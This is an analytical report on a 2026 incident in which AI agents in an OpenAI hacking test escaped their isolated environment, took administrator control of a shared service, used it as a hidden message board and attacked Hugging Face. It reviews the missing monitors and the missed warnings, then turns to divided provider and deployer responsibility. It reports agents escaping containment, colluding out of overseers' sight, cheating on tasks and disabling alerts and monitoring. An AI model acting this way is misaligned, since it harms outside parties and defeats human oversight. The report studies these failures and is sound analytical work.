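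METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's response. METR didn't see OpenAI's report in advance or check its claims. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR says it noted any omission that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyze the records. Agents running on that model had joined the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled its investigators.

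METR's report is therefore good evidence about the agents but contains very little about the people. METR estimates that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. It also finds that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's technical report emphasizes the search for solutions. Readers have to rely on OpenAI for information about the decisions that left the agents so lightly guarded.

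### The protections that were missing

In the test, ExploitGym, a model tries to break into a piece of software using one particular flaw. OpenAI runs such tests to measure how well a model can hack before deciding which safeguards its release will need. A filter that blocked the model's attempts would make it look less capable than it is, and OpenAI might then release it with safeguards that are too weak.

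| Protection | During the test | OpenAI's explanation | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against hacking | Off | They would hide the model's full ability | They would have flagged the test's high-risk answers |
| The instructions and software that surround a released model | A simpler research version | The same | They can cut attacks on outside systems more than 100-fold |
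| Automatic review of risky actions | Absent | The same | It would have flagged most dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked |
| Monitoring of the model's written reasoning | Not running | Earlier work had concentrated on coding agents | It would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |
| Isolated environment | On | It separated the agents from the internet and OpenAI's other systems | Agents got out |

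OpenAI's explanation is convincing for the filters but not for the monitoring, because a monitor that only alerts staff doesn't make a model any worse at hacking. OpenAI already had such monitors on many of its largest training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these tests. The technical report says the company had historically concentrated on coding, which describes the gap in monitoring but doesn't justify it.

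As a result, agents instructed to hack ran under fewer safeguards than ChatGPT does when a customer asks it for help with a spreadsheet. Ordinary security software still monitored the research network and raised alarms, but the isolated environment was the only layer OpenAI had designed to keep these agents from reaching outside systems.

OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" this environment. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that could fetch it from the internet. The technical report calls the arrangement a balance between security and usefulness, based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat. All the agents shared this service, and many shared one login. According to METR, the service's makers hadn't explicitly designed it to keep users' activity separate. Agents began leaving messages for each other there without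 exploiting any flaw. So at least part of the isolation depended on a product built for another purpose.

### Six weeks of warnings

Agents first reached the internet through the software service on May 26, in a training run. At about the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was or whom it told. The attack on Hugging Face came more than six weeks later.

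On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the service. The next day, a security tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network. Investigators traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and recognized that the agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other systems. But the on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't have to stop the run.

OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. One possibility is that during a hacking test, almost any sign of hacking has an innocent explanation. A security team that finds an unknown program scanning its network would normally treat it as an intruder. If the program turns out to be a test agent whose task is to break into software, the team can take the same scan as a sign that the test is working.

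The agents kept going until their activity brought down the service on July 4. A second alert followed on July 5, and this time the investigators found that somebody had taken administrator control. They shut the service down, canceled the agents' logins, blocked the routes they knew about and reported a flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. They then rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board.

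OpenAI approved a restart on July 7. Its researchers launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing power to run for days. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8, about three hours after the earliest runs that METR examined began. They broke into Hugging Face on July 11.

The restart is easier to understand than the decision of June 27, because OpenAI had just fixed the service it knew had been broken into. But the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant, although the team in May and the investigators in June had seen it. If they had known that agents had been getting out and helping each other since May, they would have had reason to doubt the whole environment, not just that service.

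Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered an attack. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data, but connected the attack to its agents only on July 20, after another internal alert. OpenAI's technical report says that some of the earlier warnings "could have" led to a faster response, while its essay says they "should have".

### Would the other safeguards have worked?

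OpenAI's findings about its missing safeguards are plausible, but they come from tests it ran itself after the event, and it calls some of them preliminary. METR thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this.

The finding about the filters is also of limited use, because ExploitGym consists of hacking. A filter that blocks hacking would have blocked the permitted work as well as the attack on Hugging Face, so switching it on would have prevented the breach largely by stopping the test.

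A hundredfold reduction in attacks on outside systems would have been valuable but perhaps not sufficient. If it had applied equally to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, 7 would still have taken part, and it took only one agent to find the login details that the others then used. (The true number might have been lower than 7, since many agents joined in only after reading other agents' messages.)

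The monitoring result is the most relevant, because OpenAI could have monitored the tests without spoiling them. But it applies to the system OpenAI was running in late August, after the company had used the incident to make its monitors better at recognizing this kind of behavior. The version available in early July would probably have done worse.

An alert also achieves nothing unless somebody acts on it. If a monitor notices dangerous activity with probability $d$, and staff then stop the activity with probability $r$, the layer fails with probability

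$$1 - dr.$$

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of dangerous activity and staff stop half of what it flags. Together they fail to stop 55% of dangerous activity. A monitor that flagged 99% would reduce this only to 50.5%, while staff who stopped 90% of what the original monitor flagged would reduce it to 19%.

OpenAI's record that summer suggests that $r$ was the bigger problem. Staff received an alert on June 27, correctly identified its source and let the run continue. On July 19, they began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after an alert. With a response that fast, a day's warning would have been enough.

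### Who had to confirm the isolation?

OpenAI built and ran the environment, so it was responsible for checking that the environment worked. Neither of its accounts names a person or team who had to certify this before the tests restarted on July 7. METR writes only that OpenAI gave its approval. JFrog was responsible for flaws in its software and worked with OpenAI to fix them, but it didn't decide to use that software as part of a barrier around hacking agents.

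Several groups at OpenAI shared the task. Researchers ran the tests, security staff answered the alerts, and other specialists studied whether models obey their instructions. OpenAI says that misbehavior by agents doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that it can take several of these teams to recognize it. This division makes it easy for responsibility to diffuse. For example, if an agent leaves notes for another agent, a security engineer may see odd model behavior, while a researcher may see a network problem.

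Outside companies had no chance to check anything. Hugging Face didn't know about the test. Agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal says its platform and isolation were not breached.

### Incidents at other companies

Other AI companies besides OpenAI have lost control of agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to METR, Anthropic had described similar cases in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR had also documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR writes that other companies' agents have also created unauthorized message boards.

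Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They allege that several of these companies were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of cases in which models acted without human direction. In their opening examples, OpenAI's agents allegedly tried to hack a university's digital library and got into an Australian government health database. One Anthropic model allegedly sent the Philadelphia police a false report, and another allegedly bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. No court has tested these claims.

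If the same thing happened at several companies, the cause is less likely to be a fault peculiar to OpenAI's management. The companies may all tend to test models with reduced safeguards and trust the environment to contain them. They may also all tend to rush because they compete with one another. A list of what agents did isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. That would require knowing, for each incident, which safeguards the company had switched off, who had confirmed the isolation and whether anyone had noticed earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI has described in some detail which safeguards it switched off and whether anyone noticed earlier signs. The nonprofits' examples don't provide as much of this information for any of the other cases.

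### Five explanations

| Explanation | Documents that support it | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| False confidence in the isolation | OpenAI's essay says that staff had validated the environment and that the monitors weren't running | Nobody has produced a record linking the two |
| Haste | OpenAI's technical report shows tests resuming two days after staff found the break-in, and California blames a culture of growth | OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about |
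| Cost | OpenAI describes its new controls as costly | No document shows anyone rejecting monitoring as too expensive |
| Poor internal communication | Both of OpenAI's accounts say that the leaders in July didn't know what others had seen | The staff on June 27 knew a good deal and still let the run continue |
| An unforeseen flaw | OpenAI's technical report describes flaws that nobody had known about | Agents had already reached the internet in May |

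Poor communication is the best-supported explanation, partly because OpenAI acknowledges in its essay that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. This explains the July 7 restart fairly well, but it explains what happened on June 27 badly unless the investigators failed to tell the on-call staff what they had found.

False confidence fits the events of June 27 better. Staff who believed that the environment would contain the agents would have had little reason to interrupt an expensive test because of scanning inside it. That belief would also explain why nobody had made monitoring these tests a priority. But this is an inference from what staff did, and they could have acted the same way for other reasons. They may have thought the agents were too weak to do harm outside the environment, or not thought about the risk.

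A company might well put off expensive safeguards until an accident forced it to act. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new controls took substantial engineering work and that OpenAI "incurred great cost". Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. But OpenAI told reporters that the controls were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, and its technical report says that many of its improvements to model training were under way well before then. If so, OpenAI had seen the need for stronger protection but was still working on it while testing models that were increasingly capable of hacking. Haste would explain that at least as well as cost.

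OpenAI could have predicted that agents would look for a weakness, though hardly the exact one they used on July 8. The agents had found others in May and June, and the purpose of the test was to measure how good they were at finding them.

These explanations can all be partly true. An unknown flaw let the agents out in July, and better communication might have stopped the tests before the agents found it. Critics of layering make the distinctive claim that the isolated environment made OpenAI less careful about everything else. The environment clearly had an effect in one respect, because OpenAI would presumably not have run a hacking test on an ordinary internet-connected computer without filters. That is risk compensation, but it is defensible because the company needed the results. Trust in the environment led OpenAI to neglect monitoring only if the company would have installed monitors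 had it trusted the environment less. The best evidence would be the notes behind the June 27 advice and any earlier proposal to monitor these tests, with the reasons for rejecting it.

### California's lawsuit

A court case might reveal such records. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections while training and experimenting with its models, that it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped, and that the attack was entirely foreseeable. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta blaming a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety,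 which fits the haste explanation. These claims have not been tested in court.

OpenAI's account supports some of the allegations, including the missing protections and the missed signs. OpenAI and the state are likely to dispute what these facts mean. OpenAI regards removing filters as necessary for an accurate test, while the state regards it as part of the danger. The state also alleges that OpenAI promised the public constant oversight of such testing. If it made that promise, its admission that the reasoning monitors weren't running could be damaging.

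The complaint and OpenAI's technical report differ on how OpenAI discovered the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The technical report attributes the discovery to OpenAI's own alert of July 19 and the investigation that followed, in which Hugging Face confirmed that both companies had found the same stolen credentials. Hugging Face had announced the attack three days before that alert.

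Bonta has also referred to 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A Bulgarian news report, *Калифорния съди OpenAI*, adds that Bonta accused the company of withholding details about them that his office had requested. He also rejected the idea that anyone could shift the blame onto machines.

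The state wants the court to order safer practices, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, about the value of the computing credits METR's investigation used. The court could count violations differently, but the orders and the lost profits would probably change OpenAI's behavior more than the penalties would.

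Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) paraphrases OpenAI's reply as saying that the suit singles it out over "a challenge that has been identified by every major AI lab". OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri pointed to the published reports and stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that the company had also adopted rules in September for disclosing such incidents even when their significance is uncertain. No court had ruled on the state's claims when these articles appeared in mid-November.

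### More layers or clearer responsibility?

Most of OpenAI's corrective steps add layers. High-risk agents must now run in stronger isolation, behind two separate sets of network controls. OpenAI is adding decoys that reveal intruders and developing automated attacks on its own defenses. It also requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. OpenAI says in its technical report that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, which directly corrects the kind of confidence in one safeguard that critics suspect.

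OpenAI is also writing a protocol that sets out which behavior staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who has the authority to pause a test or approve its restart. The last item addresses the July 7 decision. When the technical report appeared, much of this was still a plan, and OpenAI hadn't publicly named the people or posts that would hold these powers.

The most important change may be the 30-minute rule, which requires staff to pause an activity unless they can show that the alarm is false. In June, the on-call staff could apparently let a test continue unless they had a reason to stop it. Under the new rule, "it's only the hacking test" wouldn't have been enough to continue, because the alarm of June 27 was real. However, the rule applies only to alerts that OpenAI rates as most severe, and it's not clear that a network scan would qualify. OpenAI eventually wants severe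 alerts to shut down tests automatically, which would take the on-call staff out of the decision.

The extra layers could make the old problem worse if no one is clearly responsible for them. People in the experiments on paired checkers did less when they knew someone else was checking, and OpenAI now has more teams and monitors watching the same agents. Its layers may also share a weakness. According to the Associated Press, Bonta notes in his complaint that OpenAI reported in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An agent that can switch off the monitor can also keep the 30-minute rule from being triggered.

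OpenAI still has final authority over all this, as it does over releases. METR wants companies to log incidents like these systematically, and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings. OpenAI may be moving a little in that direction. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, reports that on the day of the lawsuit OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. If that is accurate, how much this helps would depend largely on whether the evaluators also cover research models that OpenAI never plans to release, like the one behind most of the attack, and whether they can stop a test or only report on it.

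## Who is responsible when model providers and application deployers rely on each other?

OpenAI could have put one person in charge of every safeguard around its hacking tests. When a deployer builds an application on a provider's model, nobody can have that role because each company controls only some of the safeguards. Each company may also expect the other to prevent harm.

### A chatbot that nobody tested

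Suppose a retailer builds a support chatbot on a provider's model. The provider has trained the model to warn people about common hazards, and under the provider's contract, the retailer is responsible for how it uses the model. The retailer writes a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) telling the chatbot to keep its answers short and rely only on the product manuals.

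A customer asks how to clean a moldy bathroom with the bleach spray and limescale remover she has bought. The chatbot finds the directions for each product and combines them. It doesn't mention that the two give off a toxic gas when mixed, because that warning wasn't in the pages it found. Without the retailer's instructions, the model would probably have given the warning.

Suppose the model gives the warning 99% of the time by itself, but only 70% of the time under the retailer's instructions. If 500 customers a year ask something similar, someone relying on the provider's tests would expect 5 missed warnings, but there would be about 150. The provider tested its model, and the retailer checked that the chatbot described its products correctly. Both did reasonable work, but neither tested how often the model gave the warning under the retailer's instructions.

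Real models can also become less safe when a deployer adapts them. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which this happened after developers gave a model documents to search, trained it further on harmless data, or slightly changed its system prompt.

Cloud computing companies divide security with their customers in a similar way, called shared responsibility. The cloud company protects its buildings, machines and underlying software, while the customer protects what it runs on them, including its data, passwords and settings. Customers often get their settings wrong, but a customer's weak password doesn't weaken the locks on the data center. The retailer's instructions, however, did weaken the provider's safety training. An AI application can therefore be unsafe even when both companies have secured their own parts of it.

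### Somebody else's part of the chain

Some engineers don't think preventing harm is their job. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems. The interviewees often saw the questions in responsible AI guidelines as outside their power, ability or responsibility, and some believed that people earlier or later in the supply chain should address them.

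In a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder and Nafus attribute this partly to modularity. Engineers build large systems from standard parts, which makes large projects manageable because each person needs to know how to use a part but not how it works. As a result, an engineer may not know whether the data behind a part was biased or what customers will do with the finished product, and people find it harder to feel responsible for things they know little about.

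These engineers thought the check was someone else's job, so this is diffused responsibility more than shirking. The interviews are good evidence of how engineers think, but they can't show how often an untested combination reaches the public. Widder and Nafus also published their findings in September 2022, before many companies began building chatbots on other companies' models.

*No One to Blame* (2026), which sorts the obstacles to AI accountability into nine categories, finds similar gaps between provider, deployer and user, and also inside companies when several teams or levels of management share responsibility. People may also shift responsibility onto users or the AI system itself.

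Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains grew out of many separate deals, without an overall design. This lack of planning has encouraged companies to assume that they have little responsibility, which benefits the powerful ones. Since people make the deals, they could also design the chains so that someone can find and correct failures.

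AI supply chains can involve far more than two companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used over 13,000 public documents to identify relationships among about 9,700 organizations. Many of these are investors, chip makers or partners that would never handle a particular chatbot. Still, a retailer might rent its model through a cloud company, buy its filter from another firm and hire yet another to combine them.

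### What each company can see

A company that accepts responsibility may still be unable to see the danger. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of what each party can see its "accountability horizon". For example, according to *Position is Power* (2025), several organizations in a chain can each add system prompt instructions to the same model, but each sees only its own. A deployer's instructions might conflict with the provider's without either company knowing.

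Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how this divides knowledge along the chain. Applied to the retailer's chatbot, it looks like this:

| Party | What it knows best | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The model's limits and known ways of failing | What the retailer sells and has told the chatbot to do |
| Retailer | Its products and instructions | How those instructions affect the model's warnings |
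| Customer | What she is about to do with the answer | Almost everything about how the chatbot works |

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a company using AI may not know about a risk. Its suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not realize they have created a risk, or the risk may come only from combining their parts, as with the missing warning.

Confidentiality is partly a choice, so contracts could let each party see more. If the provider runs the model on its own computers, the retailer's instructions pass through them, and the retailer could let the provider test those instructions. The provider could also tell its customers which kinds of instruction tend to suppress warnings. Somebody would still have to test the model and the instructions together to find risks that arise only from the combination.

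According to a review on the legal site Jotwell of Cobbe and colleagues' paper, most proposed rules assume that some party has the power to control the system. The review concludes that often no single party can legitimately be held accountable for what an algorithm decides. Even so, someone may be able to prevent a particular harm. The retailer doesn't control the model, but it decides whether to launch the chatbot, and it could have asked the chatbot about bleach before doing so.

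### Testing the whole application

Goh and colleagues, most of whom work for Singapore's government technology agency, tested two public-facing chatbots. They judged each finished application only by its answers to their prompts. They wrote 1,600 basic prompts and used standard attack techniques to turn these into 33,600 harder ones. They report that the tests revealed risks early enough for the developers to deal with them before release.

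In some of these tests, only the deployer can say what counts as a failure. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot that receives a message about self-harm. If it replied kindly and safely, a general-purpose filter would approve the reply, but the company may not want the chatbot to handle such a conversation at all. A provider that tests its model for every customer at once can't know that company's preference.

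Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that testing only the finished application can show that something went wrong, but not which parts interacted to cause it or who should fix it. They imagine an employee who tells her company's mental health chatbot that she feels overwhelmed. One component adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies her as being in crisis, and a model from another source writes a reply suited to a crisis. The company ends up with a formal report on someone who was having a stressful moment.

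Every component in this example did roughly what its makers intended. Neumann and Singh want auditors to examine how components affect each other, in addition to testing models and finished applications. They argue persuasively that such audits would help people trace failures, though they don't measure how many failures the audits would prevent. The audits would also require companies to share records they now keep private.

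Goh and colleagues want both model providers and deployers to test, but they warn that testing by deployers may shift the burden away from providers. A provider might test less if it knows that its customers have to check everything anyway.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyze this temptation as a game between a regulator, a company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it. In this report's terms, the two companies are the provider and the deployer. The game has five steps:

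1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the provider, the deployer or both.
2. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The provider builds the model and brings it to a safety level $\beta_0$.
4. The deployer raises the safety level to $\beta_1$, or leaves it where it is.
5. The product earns revenue, which the companies share. If either has walked away, both get nothing.

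In the simplest version, a safer product earns more, and each further bit of safety costs more than the last. If the provider's share of the revenue is $\delta$, the two companies' profits are

$$U_P = \delta\beta_1 - \beta_0^2, \qquad U_D = (1-\delta)\beta_1 - (\beta_1 - \beta_0)^2.$$

Suppose the two companies split the revenue evenly. Each adds safety until the cost of adding a little more equals its half of the extra revenue. That happens when each has added 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.50.

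Now the regulator requires the deployer to reach at least 0.40, a level the product already exceeds. The provider can then do nothing about safety and rely on the deployer to reach 0.40 by itself. The deployer still makes a small profit, so it goes ahead. The provider's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.20 because it no longer pays for safety, and the product's safety falls to 0.40.

Without the rule, the provider would have lost money by trying this, because the deployer would have added only its usual 0.25, leaving the provider 0.125 as its half of the revenue. The rule guarantees that the deployer will make up for the provider's neglect.

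| Minimum safety level | Provider's safety level | Final safety level | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the deployer | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1.00 for the deployer | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the provider | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 for the provider, 1.00 for the deployer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

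In this model, a rule is weak if it demands less safety than the companies would have provided without it. With an even split, a minimum below 0.375 for the deployer changes nothing, because the provider earns more by keeping its behavior the same. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and one above 0.50 raises it. But if a demanding rule applies only to the deployer, the provider can do just enough to keep the deployer in business, which leaves the deployer with no profit.

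The table assumes a fixed even split. Laufer and colleagues also work through a case in which the companies, after learning of the rule, choose the split that maximizes their combined profit. If the deployer has to reach 0.49, the provider gets about 88% of the revenue and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. The rule still lowers safety, but by much less than under the fixed split.

Rules for both companies can make both better off. In the last row, safety doubles and each company earns a third more than with no rule. The companies could agree to those safety levels voluntarily, but each would be tempted to do less, since it pays for all of its own safety work and gets only half of the resulting revenue. The deployer moves last, so it could promise to reach 1.00 and then stop at 0.75. A legal minimum makes the promise believable. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies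 ask for regulation.

However, a token duty on the provider isn't enough. If the provider has to reach 0.10 and the deployer 0.40, the provider still earns slightly more by doing only the minimum, and safety falls to 0.40. Raising the provider's minimum to 0.25 brings safety back to 0.50.

Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this simple kind where both companies receive some of the revenue, at least one weak rule for the deployer backfires. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Rules again backfired when they applied mainly to the deployer and required slightly less safety than the companies would have chosen without them.

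The result assumes that both companies obey the rule or leave the market, that safety is a single quantity, and that the deployer can see how much of it the provider has supplied and add the rest. In practice, a retailer can add a filter or rewrite its instructions, but it usually can't retrain the model. The harder it is for deployers to make up for a provider's neglect, the less the provider can cut back without losing them as customers. A deployer that can't see the neglect may not make up for it at all, which would be worse than any outcome in the table.

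The model also assumes that customers pay more for safety. They may when a chatbot's mistakes would hurt them, but they have much less reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers from misuse. If safety earned nothing, neither company would provide any without a rule, so a weak rule couldn't make things worse. The risk that a weak rule will backfire is therefore greatest where companies already have a commercial reason to be careful. Nobody has yet tested the prediction on real AI companies.

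### Whom the injured person can sue

Courts have begun to decide, case by case, who is responsible for a chatbot or a screening tool. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had relied on a chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the Canadian tribunal rejected this (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). The decision makes it harder for a deployer to blame the software, but it came from a small-claims tribunal, doesn't bind other courts, and didn't divide responsibility between the airline and any supplier.

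*Mobley v. Workday* could make suppliers responsible too. A job applicant sued Workday, whose software helps employers screen candidates. According to Blycha and colleagues, the July 2024 ruling only allowed the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent to proceed. That is a much smaller step than holding a company liable, which is how Hilbert (2026) describes the ruling in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*. If the claim eventually succeeds, a company that sells a screening tool couldn't leave all responsibility to the employers who use it. But Hilbert thinks it is unclear whether this kind of claim extends to the company that trained the underlying model.

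Hilbert also discusses *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case over a chatbot linked to a 14-year-old's suicide. The judge treated the whole chatbot as a product and declined at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech. This could help people sue over a chatbot's design without showing that someone intended its words.

### What European law adds

The EU's AI Act sets duties in advance, but it uses "provider" and "deployer" differently from this report. As Reed and colleagues point out, the Act's provider develops an AI system and its deployer uses it, which leaves no separate word for the companies in between. A retailer that builds a chatbot and launches it under its own name can be both a provider and a deployer. The company behind the model is then the provider of a general-purpose model, with separate duties.

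Since August 2025, makers of new general-purpose models have had to tell companies that build on them what the models can and can't do, with an exemption for some open-source models. This addresses the gap in what each party knows, but it doesn't require anyone to test the retailer's combined system. Makers of the most powerful models have additional duties, but these concern large-scale risks and don't cover advice about bathroom cleaning.

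The Act's main testing and oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider of such a system must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. These rules come closest to closing the gap because they give both companies duties that cover the finished system. But they don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Even then, an ordinary support chatbot would probably not count as high-risk.

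The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers compensation after an injury, treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. As Blycha and colleagues note, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after release. An injured person can claim against the maker of the finished product and the maker of any defective component. Either may have to pay the full amount, and neither can avoid paying by citing a contract with the other.

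For the customer with the bleach, this would remove much of the difficulty of working out which company was at fault. She would still have to persuade a court that the chatbot itself was defective, because the directive doesn't treat information alone as a product. If the model worked properly and only the combination was dangerous, her claim would probably be against the retailer. The directive wouldn't have helped Air Canada's passenger, who lost money but suffered no injury or property damage.

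### Dividing the blame

Even after the victim is compensated, the two companies must settle how much each should pay. Hilbert would trace the choices people made at each stage, from setting the model's training objective to monitoring the finished application, and base each party's share on how specific its choices were and how foreseeable the harm was. He concedes that existing law is not enough on its own to decide who owes what when many people have built one system.

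Reed and colleagues would keep primary responsibility with the company using the AI, but also weigh each supplier's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. (Microsoft, which sells AI to such companies, funded their research.) By these criteria, the retailer would bear most of the blame for the missing warning because it wrote the instructions, knew which products it sold together, and could have tested the chatbot cheaply. The provider's share would grow if it knew that instructions like these suppress warnings and hadn't told its customers.

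If a court counted only what the provider knew, the provider could reduce its share of responsibility by not looking. So the court would also need to ask what the provider could reasonably have found out.
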